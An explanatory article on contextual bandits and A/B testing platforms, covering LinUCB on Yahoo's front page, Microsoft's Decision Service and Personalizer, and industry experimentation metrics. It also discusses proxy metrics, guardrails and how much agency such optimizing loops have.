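# Contextual bandits and A/B testing platforms: how much agency simple optimizing systems have, and where their metrics fail

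## What a contextual bandit and an A/B test are

A contextual bandit is a machine learning problem in which a program repeatedly chooses one action from a set. It has some information about the situation at each turn, and afterwards it receives a score only for the action it chose. An A/B test is a randomized experiment that shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the outcomes. Companies use both to decide what people see online, such as which article leads a news page or how a checkout form looks. In both cases, a number computed from earlier visitors' behaviour determines what later visitors get.

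The name comes from gambling. A slot machine is a "one-armed bandit", and a gambler who faces a row of machines that look alike but pay differently has to spend money on each to find the best. Researchers call this the multi-armed bandit problem, and many call the actions "arms". "Contextual" means that the gambler gets some information before each pull. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the first application was the design of medical trials that would yield useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

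### The protocol

Take a news page with room for one lead story. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a bandit service that they built at Microsoft, and they reduce every interaction to three steps:

1. A context $x$ arrives. On the news page this is what the site holds about the visitor, such as location and browsing history.
2. The system chooses one action $a$ from those available, here one of the day's articles.
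3. The system receives a reward $r$ for that action, here 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not.

Then the next visitor arrives and the steps repeat. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, about their work on Yahoo's front page, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) point out that with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 for no click, an article's expected reward is its click-through rate. A higher reward therefore means only more clicks. The protocol also works without a human on the other side. In another application that Agarwal and colleagues list, the action is how many minutes to wait before rebooting an unresponsive machine, and the reward is the negative of the total downtime. In every case, people choose the reward, the features that make up the context, and the permitted actions. Agarwal and colleagues count this "framing" among the common difficulties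 of real applications, and their service does not directly solve it.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. The site records whether the visitor clicked the displayed article, but it gets no information about whether they would have clicked any of the others. In some other repeated choices, the person choosing can learn about the options they didn't take. An investor who buys one stock can look up that evening how all the others did, and a shop that sells a song at one price can infer that the customer would also have paid less.

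### Policy, learner and regret

The *policy* is the rule that maps a context to an action, or to a probability for each action, written $\pi(a \mid x)$. "Politics for adults, sport for teenagers" is a crude policy. The *learner* is the procedure that changes the policy in response to the logged rewards. In a large system the two usually run in different places, because the policy has to choose an action within moments of a page request, while the learner processes the logs on other machines and sends out a new policy when it has a better one. An operator can switch the learner off and leave the policy serving visitors, which makes it a *frozen policy*. The policy, the learner, the logging and the redeployment together form the *bandit loop*. The distinction matters because some claims, such as that the system adapts to its readers, are true of the loop but false of a frozen policy.

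Theorists judge a bandit method by its *regret*, which is the reward that it gives up compared with always choosing the best action. For $T$ visitors, the definition that Li and colleagues give amounts to

$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(\mu_t(b_t) - \mu_t(a_t)\bigr),$$

where $\mu_t(a)$ stands for the expected reward of action $a$ with visitor $t$, $a_t$ for the action that the system took, and $b_t$ for the action with the highest expected reward for that visitor. Suppose that article A has a click rate of 4% and article B one of 5%, for everybody. A page that shows A to 10,000 visitors then has a regret of 100 clicks. The word sounds psychological, but the quantity appears nowhere inside the running system. To compute it one would need the true click rate of every article for every visitor, and if the site had those figures it would have no learning problem. Regret is a yardstick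 for whoever analyses the method.

### Exploration and the epsilon-greedy rule

The obvious rule, showing whichever article has the best record so far, can get stuck on the worse article. Suppose the site shows B, the better article, to its first 20 visitors. If B's click rate is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of them clicks, which leaves its estimated rate at zero. Once A gets a single click, its estimate stays above zero, so the rule never shows B again and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. More traffic does not help, since all of it goes to A. Agarwal and colleagues note that, in general, a system without exploration reinforces its own biased decisions, however large its dataset grows.

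The remedy is *exploration*, which means deliberately randomizing actions so that the system gathers data on options it would otherwise pass over. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents the *epsilon-greedy* rule as the simplest version. With a small probability $\epsilon$ the system picks an action uniformly at random, and the rest of the time it picks the action that currently looks best. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and ten articles, the current favourite goes to 91% of visitors and each of the other nine to 1%. In a contextual bandit the action that looks best depends on the visitor, so the system computes its current policy's choice for each visitor and, one time in ten, replaces it with a random action.

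Every article keeps getting some traffic under this rule, so each estimated click rate converges on the true one. But with a fixed $\epsilon$, a constant share of visitors still sees random articles long after it is clear which is best. Operators can shrink $\epsilon$ over time, and Li and colleagues note that with a suitable schedule the regret per visitor falls to zero. Another family of methods replaces random exploration by adding to each estimate a margin for its uncertainty and choosing the action with the highest total. An article with little data has a wide margin, so it can be chosen even when its estimate is low. For the plain bandit without contexts, the best achievable regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{AT}$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the number of visitors, so quadrupling the visitors only doubles the regret.

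### Between supervised learning and full reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, the most familiar kind of machine learning, every example comes with the right answer. If a program labels a photograph "cat" and the true label is "dog", it can use the true label to score every answer it could have given, so it doesn't need to explore. In a bandit problem, the program gets feedback only on the action it took.

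Full reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, because there an action changes the situation in which the next action takes place. A chess move alters the board, and the reward may come forty moves later, so the learner has to work out which of the earlier moves deserve the credit. The usual device is the *return*, a sum of present and future rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

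The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps from now counts as 0.86. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls such a system completely "myopic". A bandit learner is myopic in this sense. It scores the article it displays by whether the visitor clicks, and ignores anything the visitor does next week. The entry on *Associative Reinforcement Learning* in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining, which treats the same problem under an older name, says that a solution needs generalization and exploration, "but not temporal credit assignment". It lists "one-step reinforcement learning" as a synonym.

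### The independence assumption

What entitles a bandit learner to ignore next week is an assumption: later contexts do not depend on earlier actions. Murphy writes it as

$$p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, a_t) = p(w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the state of the world, which in a bandit problem is the context. Neither the previous state nor the system's action makes any difference to what comes next. Murphy spells out the consequence, that "the agent has no effect on the external environment", apart from the reward it collects.

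If this holds, each visitor is an independent draw, and myopia doesn't reduce total clicks. The learner can maximize the total by getting the most from each visitor in turn. The only reason to give up a likely click now is to learn something that will help with later visitors. So a designer who wants to maximize clicks "in the long run" can still build a learner that optimizes one click at a time.

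Some versions of the assumption are stricter than others. Agarwal and colleagues start from a stationary world, in which contexts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and so are the rewards for a given context and action. They acknowledge that real applications have only periods of near-stationarity, and they saw breaking news shift the interests of a whole readership. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* begins with a weaker version, in which contexts can follow any sequence as long as whatever produces them does not react to the system's choices. This version allows for an election night, but neither version allows for a reader whose tastes have changed because of what the page showed last month.

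This is an assumption about the world, and the software does not guarantee it. It is plausible as an approximation for a stream of different people who each visit once, and Li and colleagues defend independence as possibly reasonable "for different users". It is harder to defend when the same people return every day and their browsing history is part of the context, since the page's earlier choices affected that history.

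*Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues, 2025), based on work on advertising at Criteo, describes contextual bandits as "only approximations of real systems", because a recommendation may slightly change the user's state and the rewards that follow. One of the team's models beat the existing production system in estimates from held-out logs, but its performance on live traffic did not match the forecast. They suspect small sequence effects of this kind, but they have not shown this and cannot say why their other methods suffered less. The learner has no term for such effects, whether or not they caused the mismatch. The equation above cannot settle whether a myopic system can nonetheless come to change its users, because it rules out that possibility by assumption.

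### A/B tests and their metrics

An A/B test measures whether one version is better than another, which is a narrower task than a bandit's. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) describes the usual procedure. The company randomly assigns users to a treatment group, which gets the change, or a control group, which does not. It collects usage data for a period fixed in advance, turns the data into metrics, and applies statistical tests to see whether the groups differ by more than chance would explain. Random assignment balances the groups in everything else, so a difference beyond noise can be attributed to the change.

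An A/B test normally randomizes by user, whereas epsilon-greedy randomizes again at each visit. Someone who saw the new layout on Monday should see it again on Thursday. Li, Jamkhande and colleagues (2022), in *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments*, list this consistency among the requirements for an assignment algorithm, along with independence between the hundreds of tests a company may run at once. A bandit's learner also updates the policy by itself, while in A/B testing people or programs have to propose the variants and decide which to keep. Together with the testing platform, they form the *platform loop*.

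A variant may raise clicks but lower subscriptions, so the company needs a rule for choosing between the variants. The *overall evaluation criterion*, or OEC, is the metric, or weighted set of metrics, used to decide. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) says that an OEC removes the problem of contradictory results, but warns that developing a good one generally takes long research and strong agreement within the organization, and that a large company with diverse businesses may need more than one.

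An A/B test often can't measure the outcome a company cares about. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report that experts from 15 online platforms say a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, which is too short to observe the long-term business results the platforms prioritize. Sometimes the goal is visible during the test but barely moves. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) gives the example of a subscription service that can see who has stayed at the end of an experiment, although most product changes affect retention too little to detect. The standard sample-size formula, which Chou sets out, divides by the square of the effect, so small effects require large samples. If 90% of subscribers normally stay, a test needs about 1.1 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of a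 tenth of a percentage point, at the usual one-sided 5% threshold. Engagement responds more readily to product changes, so experimenters use it as a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is slow, costly or impossible to measure.

Retention is itself a proxy, at least from the user's side. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) remark in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that people on Twitter presumably aim to add something to their lives, not to spend as much time there as possible. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A *Goodhart effect* occurs in a particular system when optimizing a proxy weakens or reverses its link to the goal. Clicks may track readers' interest well enough on a page where editors choose the articles by judgment. Once a loop selects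 articles for clicks, headlines that promise more than the article delivers appear more often, and a click becomes a weaker sign of interest.

Writers on reinforcement learning call any program that picks actions in a loop with its surroundings an "agent". The glossary of Gilbert and colleagues adds that the agent is "directing its activity toward achieving goals". Does a loop that counts clicks on a news page fit that description, and if so, how much agency does it have? Whatever the answer, there is also a practical question of where raising the metric stops serving the purpose it was chosen for.

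## The news recommenders at Yahoo and Microsoft

A bandit loop's degree of agency depends on what it stores, what it computes and which parts people set by hand. Engineers at Yahoo and Microsoft each published an unusually full account of a news recommender, and together the two accounts cover the whole loop. The Yahoo work explains the decision rule, though its main result comes from recorded traffic rather than a live trial. The Microsoft work describes the system built around such a rule, on a news page with tens of millions of users.

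### LinUCB on Yahoo's front page

In 2009 the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page, the Today Module, offered four articles, one in a large "story" position with a picture and a summary. Editors picked the candidate articles and refreshed the pool every hour. Li and colleagues wanted a program that would choose the story article for each visitor to get the most clicks.

Yahoo had more than a thousand raw features for describing a user: gender, age bracket, location and about a thousand categories of past behaviour on its sites. The team reduced these to six numbers. They used random traffic recorded in September 2008 to estimate which sorts of user click on which sorts of article, then grouped users with similar tastes into five clusters. Five of the numbers measure how close a user is to each cluster. The sixth is always 1, which lets the model give each article a baseline click rate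 for all users.

The rule that uses these numbers is LinUCB, a linear version of the "upper confidence bound" methods that add a margin for uncertainty to each estimate. For a visitor with features $x$, every article $a$ in the pool gets a score:

$$\text{score}(a) = x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$$

The first term is the estimated click probability. The program computes it by multiplying each of the visitor's six features by the article's coefficient for that feature and adding up the results. It fits the six coefficients, $\hat\theta_a$, to the article's record of clicks by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls coefficients towards zero so that a handful of early clicks cannot produce extreme values.

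The second term is the uncertainty bonus. The matrix $A_a$ starts as the identity matrix and grows by $xx^\top$ each time the page shows the article to a visitor with features $x$. The bonus is therefore small for the kinds of visitors who have often seen the article and large for others. Engineers set its weight, $\alpha$, and the page shows the article with the highest sum of the two terms.

With only the constant feature, the estimate becomes clicks divided by (showings + 1), and the bonus becomes $\alpha$ divided by the square root of (showings + 1). If $\alpha = 0.2$, article A, with 500 clicks from 9,999 showings, scores 0.050 + 0.002 = 0.052. Article B, with 4 clicks from 99 showings, scores 0.040 + 0.020 = 0.060. The page shows B, although A has the higher click rate, because B could still turn out to be the better article. If B keeps earning clicks at 4%, its score falls below A's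 after about 280 total showings, and the page switches to A.

LinUCB computes one score per article and picks the article with the highest score. This step is so simple that it is debatable whether to call it search. The algorithm makes no random draws, so it picks the same article given the same history and visitor, except when the top scores tie.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Li and colleagues could not use ordinary logs to measure how well LinUCB would do, because those logs hold clicks only for articles the old system had picked. But in May 2009, Yahoo had shown articles chosen uniformly at random from the pool on a random subset of visits. The team replayed these visits one at a time, giving the algorithm the visitor's features and the candidate articles, then comparing its choice with the article actually shown. If the two matched, the evaluator counted the recorded click or non-click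 and passed it to the algorithm to learn from. If they differed, the evaluator discarded the visit and left the algorithm unchanged.

With $K$ articles in the pool, any choice has a $1/K$ chance of matching the random draw, so the retained visits are a fair sample of all visits. Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of events has the same probability under replay as on live traffic. Replay keeps only about one visit in $K$, so with a pool of 20 articles, 33 million logged visits would leave about 1.65 million usable ones.

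The proof assumes that visits are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so replay cannot be used to test whether LinUCB would change its readers. The people in the logs had been reading Yahoo as it was in 2009, and their later visits do not reflect what LinUCB would have shown them earlier.

The team tuned each algorithm on one day of traffic and then ran it once on a week of more than 33 million events. They reported clicks in two conditions. In a "learning bucket" the algorithm explores as it normally would, and in a "deployment bucket" the page just shows whichever article has the highest current estimate. To keep Yahoo's real click rates confidential, they divided every rate by that of a policy that picks at random. Four of the methods separate the effect of the visitor features from that of the uncertainty bonus:

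| Method | Visitor features | Uncertainty bonus | Deployment bucket | Learning bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | no | no | 1.596 | 1.326 |
| Upper confidence bound | no | yes | 1.594 | 1.569 |
| Epsilon-greedy with features | yes | no | 1.769 | 1.309 |
| LinUCB | yes | yes | 1.795 | 1.647 |

The paper's best-known figure, a 12.5% gain in clicks over a context-free bandit, compares LinUCB with plain epsilon-greedy in the deployment bucket. Most of that gain comes from the features, since epsilon-greedy with the same features gains 10.8%. LinUCB also beat 1.615, the best score any context-free method could have achieved with hindsight. LinUCB's exploration bonus matters more when data are scarce and in the learning bucket, where random exploration loses clicks by showing poor articles. With 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shares some coefficients between articles beat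 epsilon-greedy by 20% in the deployment bucket.

### The four steps of Microsoft's Decision Service

Few sites would serve random articles to a large share of their visitors just to keep good logs. Microsoft's Decision Service relaxes that requirement. It accepts any randomized policy, provided that the system records the probability of each choice at the moment it makes it. John Langford, who had worked on the Yahoo paper, was also on the Microsoft team. As Agarwal and colleagues describe it, the service runs in a loop of four steps:

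1. Explore. When a reader requests the page, software on the site's own servers applies the current policy, with some randomization, and returns an article. It also sends a record to the log containing the context, the chosen action, the probability of that choice and a key that identifies the event.
2. Log. If the reader clicks, the browser reports the reward under the same key. A joining service waits for a fixed time, matches rewards to decisions and can enter a default such as zero where none has arrived.
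3. Learn. The learner takes in the completed records one after another and adjusts its model, which in these deployments was linear, as at Yahoo.
4. Deploy. The learner regularly saves a copy of the model, and the software on the site's servers fetches the newest one.

The system holds every record for the full period, even when the click comes immediately. Otherwise, records for articles that attract quick clicks would reach the learner first. Agarwal and colleagues mention clickbait as a case where this temporarily biases the system.

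The software seeds its random number generator with the event's key and the application's identifier, and it records which version of the policy it used, so engineers can rerun any decision and get the same article. The team used this to trace one badly performing MSN model to a bug that had reset the permitted range of its predictions.

### Inverse propensity scoring

The recorded probabilities let engineers estimate how a policy would have performed without running it. The simplest method is *inverse propensity scoring*. It keeps the visits on which the candidate policy $\pi$ agrees with the log, and divides each reward by the probability of the logged action:

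$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t) = a_t\}\,\frac{r_t}{p_t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of logged visits, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the policy's choice matches the logged action and 0 otherwise. Suppose a page receives 1,000 visits and shows politics with probability 0.9 and sport with probability 0.1. Politics is shown 900 times and gets 45 clicks, and sport is shown 100 times and gets 8 clicks. For the policy "always politics", the formula gives 45/0.9 = 50 clicks per 1,000 visits, or 5%. For "always sport", it gives 8/0.1 = 80 clicks, or 8%.

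In this example the raw click rates are also 5% and 8%, because every visitor faced the same probabilities. The weighting matters when the probabilities depend on the visitor. Suppose a page has 1,000 adult and 1,000 teenage visitors, and shows sport to 10% of the adults and 90% of the teenagers. If sport gets 2 clicks from the 100 adults and 90 from the 900 teenagers, its raw click rate is 9.2%. This rate is inflated because most of the showings went to teenagers, who like sport more. Inverse propensity scoring gives (2/0.1 + 90/0.9)/2,000 = 6%, the correct rate for a page that shows sport to everyone.

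The estimate is correct on average but can be noisy. In the first example each sport click counts ten times, so a ninth click would have raised the estimate from 8% to 9%. The standard error is nearly three percentage points, about as large as the gap between sport and politics. The noise increases as the logged action gets rarer, and if the action had zero probability of being chosen, the log contains no data on it to reweight.

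The same log can be used to score any number of policies, including ones devised after the visits took place, which is far more efficient than running an A/B test for each. The learner also uses the log this way when it searches the possible settings of its model for a policy with a high estimated reward.

### What happened on MSN

MSN's homepage used the service to order news stories. The context for logged-in readers included their age, location and the topics of stories they had clicked on before. For other readers, it was only location. Editors supplied the candidates, typically a few dozen articles. The service learned to maximize clicks on the most prominent slot of a page segment and then used the same policy to fill the other slots.

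Agarwal and colleagues report that the system explored with epsilon-greedy at 33%, waited 10 minutes for a click and sent a new model to the servers every 5 minutes. A third of traffic is a lot of exploration, but a lower rate would make the estimates even noisier. With 30 articles, each one outside the current favourite would appear on about 1.1% of visits, so a click on it would count about 90 times in the estimates. Exploration also did less harm here than it would on an unfiltered site, because an editor had chosen every article.

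MSN first ran the service in an A/B test against the editors' ordering, which had beaten earlier machine-learning attempts. Clicks rose by more than 25% over two weeks on one segment of the page, the Slate. They rose by 5.3% on another, the Panel. Agarwal and colleagues consider the Panel result more significant because that segment had ten times the traffic. Sessions per user and average session length held steady or improved, and the researchers conclude that clicks were aligned with longer-term goals "in this case". They give no figures for either measure, and two weeks is a short time to see reading habits change. In early 2016 MSN made the service the default for all logged-in users.

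Other customers had different baselines. The media company Complex, with only about 35,000 events a day, gained more than 30% over its editors' choices. TrackRevenue, which picks landing pages for advertisements inside apps, gained 18% in revenue over a bandit that ignored context, so its figure, like Yahoo's, measures what the context adds.

To measure what happens when learning stops, the team also trained a policy on one day of MSN data and tested it, frozen, on the next two. On the second day it achieved 73% of the click rate of a policy trained that day, and on the third day 46%, because both the articles and readers' interests had changed. In a separate replay of one day's traffic, a policy trained from scratch overtook the editors' ordering after 65,000 interactions, about a minute's worth at 1,000 requests a second, and finished the day 42% ahead. If the same-day policies in the three-day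 test had a similar lead, the frozen policy would have fallen well behind the editors by the third day. The system's ability to pick popular stories therefore depended mostly on continued learning, since any one policy was useful only briefly.

### Errors in the log

A loop of this kind improves whatever its log records, so mistakes in the log turn into mistakes in the policy. Agarwal and colleagues split a day of MSN data at random, planted errors in the 80% that they used for training, and tested the resulting policy on the clean remainder. With correct logs, the performance estimated in training came within 5% of the performance in testing. With faulty logs, the two differed by these factors:

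| Planted error | Training estimate against test result |
|---|---|
| Browsing history replaced by default values in 20% of records | 1.2 times |
| Clicks on the two most popular articles reach the learner early | 1.3 times |
| Demographic features missing from one stage | 2.4 times |
| Overrides recorded in place of the system's choice in 10% of records | 3.0 times |
| A feature that marks the article the page showed | 8.7 times |

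The team had met all of these errors in practice except the one involving early clicks. The override error arises when editors lock a breaking story into a slot. Suppose the system picks an article that had a 1% chance of selection, and the editors' story replaces it. If the log records the editors' story with that 1% probability, each click on it counts 100 times, although every reader at that moment was certain to see it.

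The marked article causes a larger error because the learner can use the mark to produce a policy that copies the log. Such a policy matches every record, so inverse propensity scoring counts every click toward its estimated click rate. In the example of politics and sport, the estimate would be (45/0.9 + 8/0.1)/1,000 = 13%, though neither subject has a click rate above 8%. On live traffic the mark does not exist until after the decision, so the apparent gain disappears. The Decision Service prevents these failures by recording the context, action and probability at the point of decision, before other software can alter them.

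### From the Decision Service to Personalizer

Microsoft announced the Decision Service in July 2016 and released a preview of a packaged version, Custom Decision Service, in May 2017. Microsoft explained that, in the simplest case, a customer added a few lines of code to a site and supplied a feed of candidate content, and the service determined the features automatically. Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the preview as a successful pilot and says that it became Personalizer, a product on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

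Personalizer kept the four steps but left more of the choices to the customer. The customer's application sent a list of actions, received one back, and then reported a reward between 0 and 1, which it computed using its own business rules. The service explored by epsilon-greedy, and Microsoft called how much to explore "a business decision". In apprentice mode, the service always returned the customer's existing default choice while the model learned from the results.

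Microsoft's *Use cases for Personalizer* told customers to keep unsuitable items off the list of actions, and to be careful with consequential or irreversible choices that short-term signals should not decide. It advised against ranking specific loans and insurance products, partly because judging such recommendations takes years and requires information "beyond the click".

Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023, and its *Ending Support in 2026* gives 1 October 2026 as the retirement date. The company recommended that customers move to an open-source version of the loop, and the method is still in use.

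Spotify has used a contextual bandit on its Home page since March 2025. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which picks the proportion of music to podcasts. A separate ranking program then fills the page to match. The reward is 1 if the user streams anything from the page. The system explores in 1.5% of its decisions, compared with 33% at MSN. The team found that uniformly random mixes strayed too far from what people wanted, so the system tries mixes close to the user's past listening.

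Spotify tested the bandit against a mix computed from each user's previous 90 days. The rate at which displayed podcasts led to a stream rose by 36.6%, but total minutes streamed rose by only 1.28%. Feijer and colleagues acknowledge that their reward covers only short-term engagement.

The American retailer Target uses LinUCB in nearly the form that Yahoo's engineers gave it. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the algorithm chooses 7 of 18 recommendation panels, such as "Users also Viewed", and orders them on product pages. The reward is a click, and the model retrains every day. In a live A/B test of almost two weeks against a fixed ordering, the click rate rose by 4.9% on the web and 2.4% in the app. The rate of completed orders rose by 2.8% on the web and 0.23% in the app.

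Yahoo and Microsoft made it possible to compare bandit algorithms offline by randomizing their choices and recording the probabilities. Rath and colleagues call such comparison "inherently infeasible" because logs contain rewards only for the actions that the running policy took, which is true of logs from a fixed ordering. LinUCB poses a further problem because it makes no random draws, so its logs give each action a probability of 1 or 0. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes one remedy, a LinUCB system that chooses among five push messages and makes 10% of its decisions uniformly at random. Its developers used that 10% to compare candidate rewards.

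### What the loop controls

For all their traffic, these systems have few inputs and fewer outputs. The two news recommenders divide the work between program and people as follows:

| | Yahoo, in replay | MSN, live |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the visitor | six numbers derived from demographics, location and past behaviour | demographics, location and topics of earlier clicks; location alone if not logged in |
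| Feedback | click on the story article | click within 10 minutes |
| What the program chooses | one article for one position | articles for the slots of a page segment |
| What learning changes | a six-by-six matrix and six running totals per article | the weights of a linear model |
| Who supplies the articles | editors, hourly | editors |
| Who sets reward, features and exploration | engineers | engineers |
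| Who can override a choice | not part of the test | editors, by locking a slot |

The only direct effect either program has is to select and order items that someone else has approved. Neither can write a headline, add an article to the pool, request another fact about the reader or redefine its reward. The MSN program can indirectly influence its own inputs, because its context includes the topics of earlier clicks.

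People also decide how much each outcome is worth. In early 2025, Dream11, a fantasy-sports company, tested a bandit that chose which contests to show each of 6 million users. According to *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026), its developers weighted revenue at 1.0 in the reward, and short-term engagement and long-term retention at 0.5 each. Different weights would have made the same algorithm favour different contests.

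Withdrawing a bad policy was also up to the operators. The Decision Service could estimate in real time how the current policy compared with a safe alternative, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a site could use these estimates to roll back a policy automatically. When they wrote, several customers planned to base alerts on the estimates, but none had put such alerts into production.

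## A/B testing platforms as a slower selection process

The bandits at Yahoo and MSN could choose only among articles that editors had supplied. An A/B testing platform has no fixed list of options, because staff can propose any change they can build, from a new shade of blue to a new ranking algorithm. It is also far slower than a bandit, and a person usually approves each change before all users get it. Much of the public record on these platforms comes from Ron Kohavi, who started Microsoft's platform in 2006 and has promoted the method ever since, so many of the best-documented cases are from Microsoft.

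### One cycle

Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009), in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, describe a proposal to add three shopping offers to the MSN home page. It went through the usual steps:

1. Someone proposes a change. MSN's advertising marketers expected the offers to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. The existing page was the control, and the page with the offers was the treatment.
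2. The platform assigns users at random. It typically feeds each user's identifier into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for that user. MSN ran its test on 5% of American home-page users for 12 days.
3. The platform computes the OEC and other metrics for each group. With the offers, the click rate and the number of page views per user per day each fell by 0.35%, and both drops were statistically significant.
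4. People decide. The MSN team put a price on each lost click, based partly on what Microsoft paid search engines to bring in a visitor. The losses came to more than the expected revenue, so the team dropped the idea.
5. The winner becomes the baseline. The old page stayed, and the next proposal had to beat it. If the offers had won, the next proposal would have had to beat the page that included them.

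The two groups have to run at the same time, because ordinary changes in traffic are often larger than the effect being measured. In a two-week test at MSN Real Estate, the treatment's click rate was about 2% above the control's in each week. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues calculate that comparing the treatment's second week with the control's first would have shown an 11% gain.

### Guardrail metrics and the decision to ship

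A *guardrail metric* is a measure that a change must not make worse, no matter how much the change raises the OEC. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of their A/B testing textbook, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) compare software crashes to passenger safety on a cruise ship. They add that a company could get the same effect as a guardrail by giving safety a very high weight in the OEC. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (2025) gives a simple rule that a change ships only if at least one success metric improves significantly and no metric shows a regression.

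When a guardrail metric worsens, a team can rework the change instead of dropping it. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once tested ads with extra links to sections of the advertiser's site. As Kohavi (2013) recounts in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, revenue rose but user metrics fell, probably because the ads took up more of the page. The team then showed fewer ads per search. The new version still raised revenue by tens of millions of dollars a year, without hurting user metrics.

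Spotify requires guardrails on every test. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, Rydberg (2026) attributes the rollbacks to regressions that guardrails detected. But Rydberg's explanation also covers features that merely failed to improve their target, so the 42% figure overstates how often guardrails alone stop a change. The article is also marketing, since it appears on the site where Spotify sells its testing platform.

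When the main metric rises and a guardrail falls, Rydberg leaves the decision to people, who have to judge how large the drop is and whether it will last. A result can be hard to interpret even when no guardrail falls. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) gives examples from the short-video platform ShareChat, where a variant might bring fewer but longer sessions, or more views but fewer engagements. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted agreed that measured effects are only one of several inputs to a launch decision.

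Stopping a test is more automated than shipping a change. According to Kohavi, by 2013 Bing's platform sent e-mail alerts about poorly performing experiments and shut down the most harmful ones by itself.

### Hill-climbing on the OEC

Write $f(s)$ for the OEC that version $s$ of a product achieves. In cycle $t$ someone proposes a variant $s'$ of the current version $s_t$, and the company applies a rule close to this one:

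$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s' & \text{if the test shows } f(s') > f(s_t) \\ s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Computer scientists call this procedure *hill climbing*. It takes a step, keeps it if it leads upwards, and repeats. Kohavi, Tang and Xu also use the term and describe the OEC as the height of the terrain.

Suppose a team has 30 ideas in a year. Ten would raise the OEC by 0.5% each, ten would do nothing, and ten would lower it by 0.5% each. If the team launches all 30, the gains and losses cancel out. If it tests them without error and ships only the ten good ones, the OEC rises by about 5%. The ideas are the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from choosing which ones to ship.

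The rule has this effect whatever people are trying to do. A designer may want a tidier page, and an engineer may want to remove old code. The assignment software only sorts users into groups, and the statistical software only compares averages. The OEC can rise for years even though no person or program is planning to raise it.

People often do have such a plan. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a team of several hundred at Bing whose task was to raise a single OEC by 2% every year. The company measured the team's progress by adding up the effects of all the changes it shipped.

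People can know the goal without knowing which changes will achieve it. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues asked Microsoft staff to predict the results of eight past A/B tests, with three possible answers for each. More than 200 people replied, and they got 2.3 right on average, compared with the 2.7 expected from guessing. Kohavi's team may have picked tests with surprising results, which would make the staff look worse at predicting than they were. Before another test, of six designs for a house-search box, 21 people tried to pick the winner and three succeeded, about as many as guessing would give. If people predict this poorly, most of the platform's progress toward its goal comes from the selection step.

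Hill climbing by small steps can end on a low peak. Kohavi, Tang and Xu therefore advise companies to try a few radical ideas as well, although most of these fail. Bing spent two years and more than $25 million on integrating social media into its search results, then gave up because the key metrics had not improved.

People can also change the metric or override it. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, recommend adjusting the overall evaluation criterion (OEC) every year. At Bing, executives and analysts rejected the total number of searches as a measure of success because poor results make people search more. They decided to aim for fewer searches per task and more tasks per user. Bing's advertising team shipped its changes in monthly packages and sometimes released a package that it knew would lower revenue, for example to meet a legal requirement.

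### How many experiments, and how many succeed

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. They cite more than 25,000 for Booking.com and about 100,000 for Microsoft, whose central platform ran only 54 in its first three years. They also cite a 2019 report from 13 organizations, which found that most experiments last two weeks or less.

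A single change often needs several such runs. Kevic, Murphy and colleagues analysed 21,220 Bing experiments in *Characterizing Experimentation in Continuous Deployment* (2017) and found that the process took 42 days on average, including repeated runs of one or two weeks. Bing shipped the code from 33.4% of the experiments.

In the best-known estimate, from 2009, Kohavi, Crook and colleagues reported that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the rest made the metric worse. They did not say how many experiments the estimate was based on. They acknowledged that teams tend to test the ideas they are unsure of, which would lower the success rate, but noted that Amazon commonly tested every new feature and still had a success rate below 50%.

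Win rates are lower for products that have already been through years of testing. Two parts of Spotify run about 80% of its experiments, and about 12% of those experiments produce a win. Spotify prefers to quote its "learning rate" of about 64%, which also counts tests that detect harm or reliably show no effect.

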